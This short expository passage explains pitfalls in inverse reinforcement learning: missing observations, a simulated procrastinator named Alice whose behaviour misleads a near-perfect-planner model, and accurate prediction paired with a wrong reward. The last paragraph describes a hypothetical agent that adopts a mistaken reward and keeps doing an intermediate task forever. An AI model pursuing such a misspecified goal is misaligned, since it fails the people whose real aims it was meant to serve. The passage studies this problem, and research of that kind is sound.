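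Records of behaviour often leave out what the person knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how much this missing information might matter by adding one hidden variable to each recorded sequence of decisions. A small estimate gives more confidence in using the recorded data, though the method is not meant to recover the missing facts.

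People also plan imperfectly. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and waits until the last one. A perfect planner would start at once or never, so after six days, a program that assumes she plans almost perfectly assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally writes it, the program attributes her behaviour to random noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A program that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

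A model can predict behavior accurately and still have the wrong reward. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model that treats the task as rewarding in itself predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A more realistic model that made slightly more errors would look worse on predictive accuracy, even if its reward matched the person's real goal.

An agent that adopted the mistaken reward might do the boring task forever. In the three-state example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, even a small reward for the intermediate state can keep the agent there.
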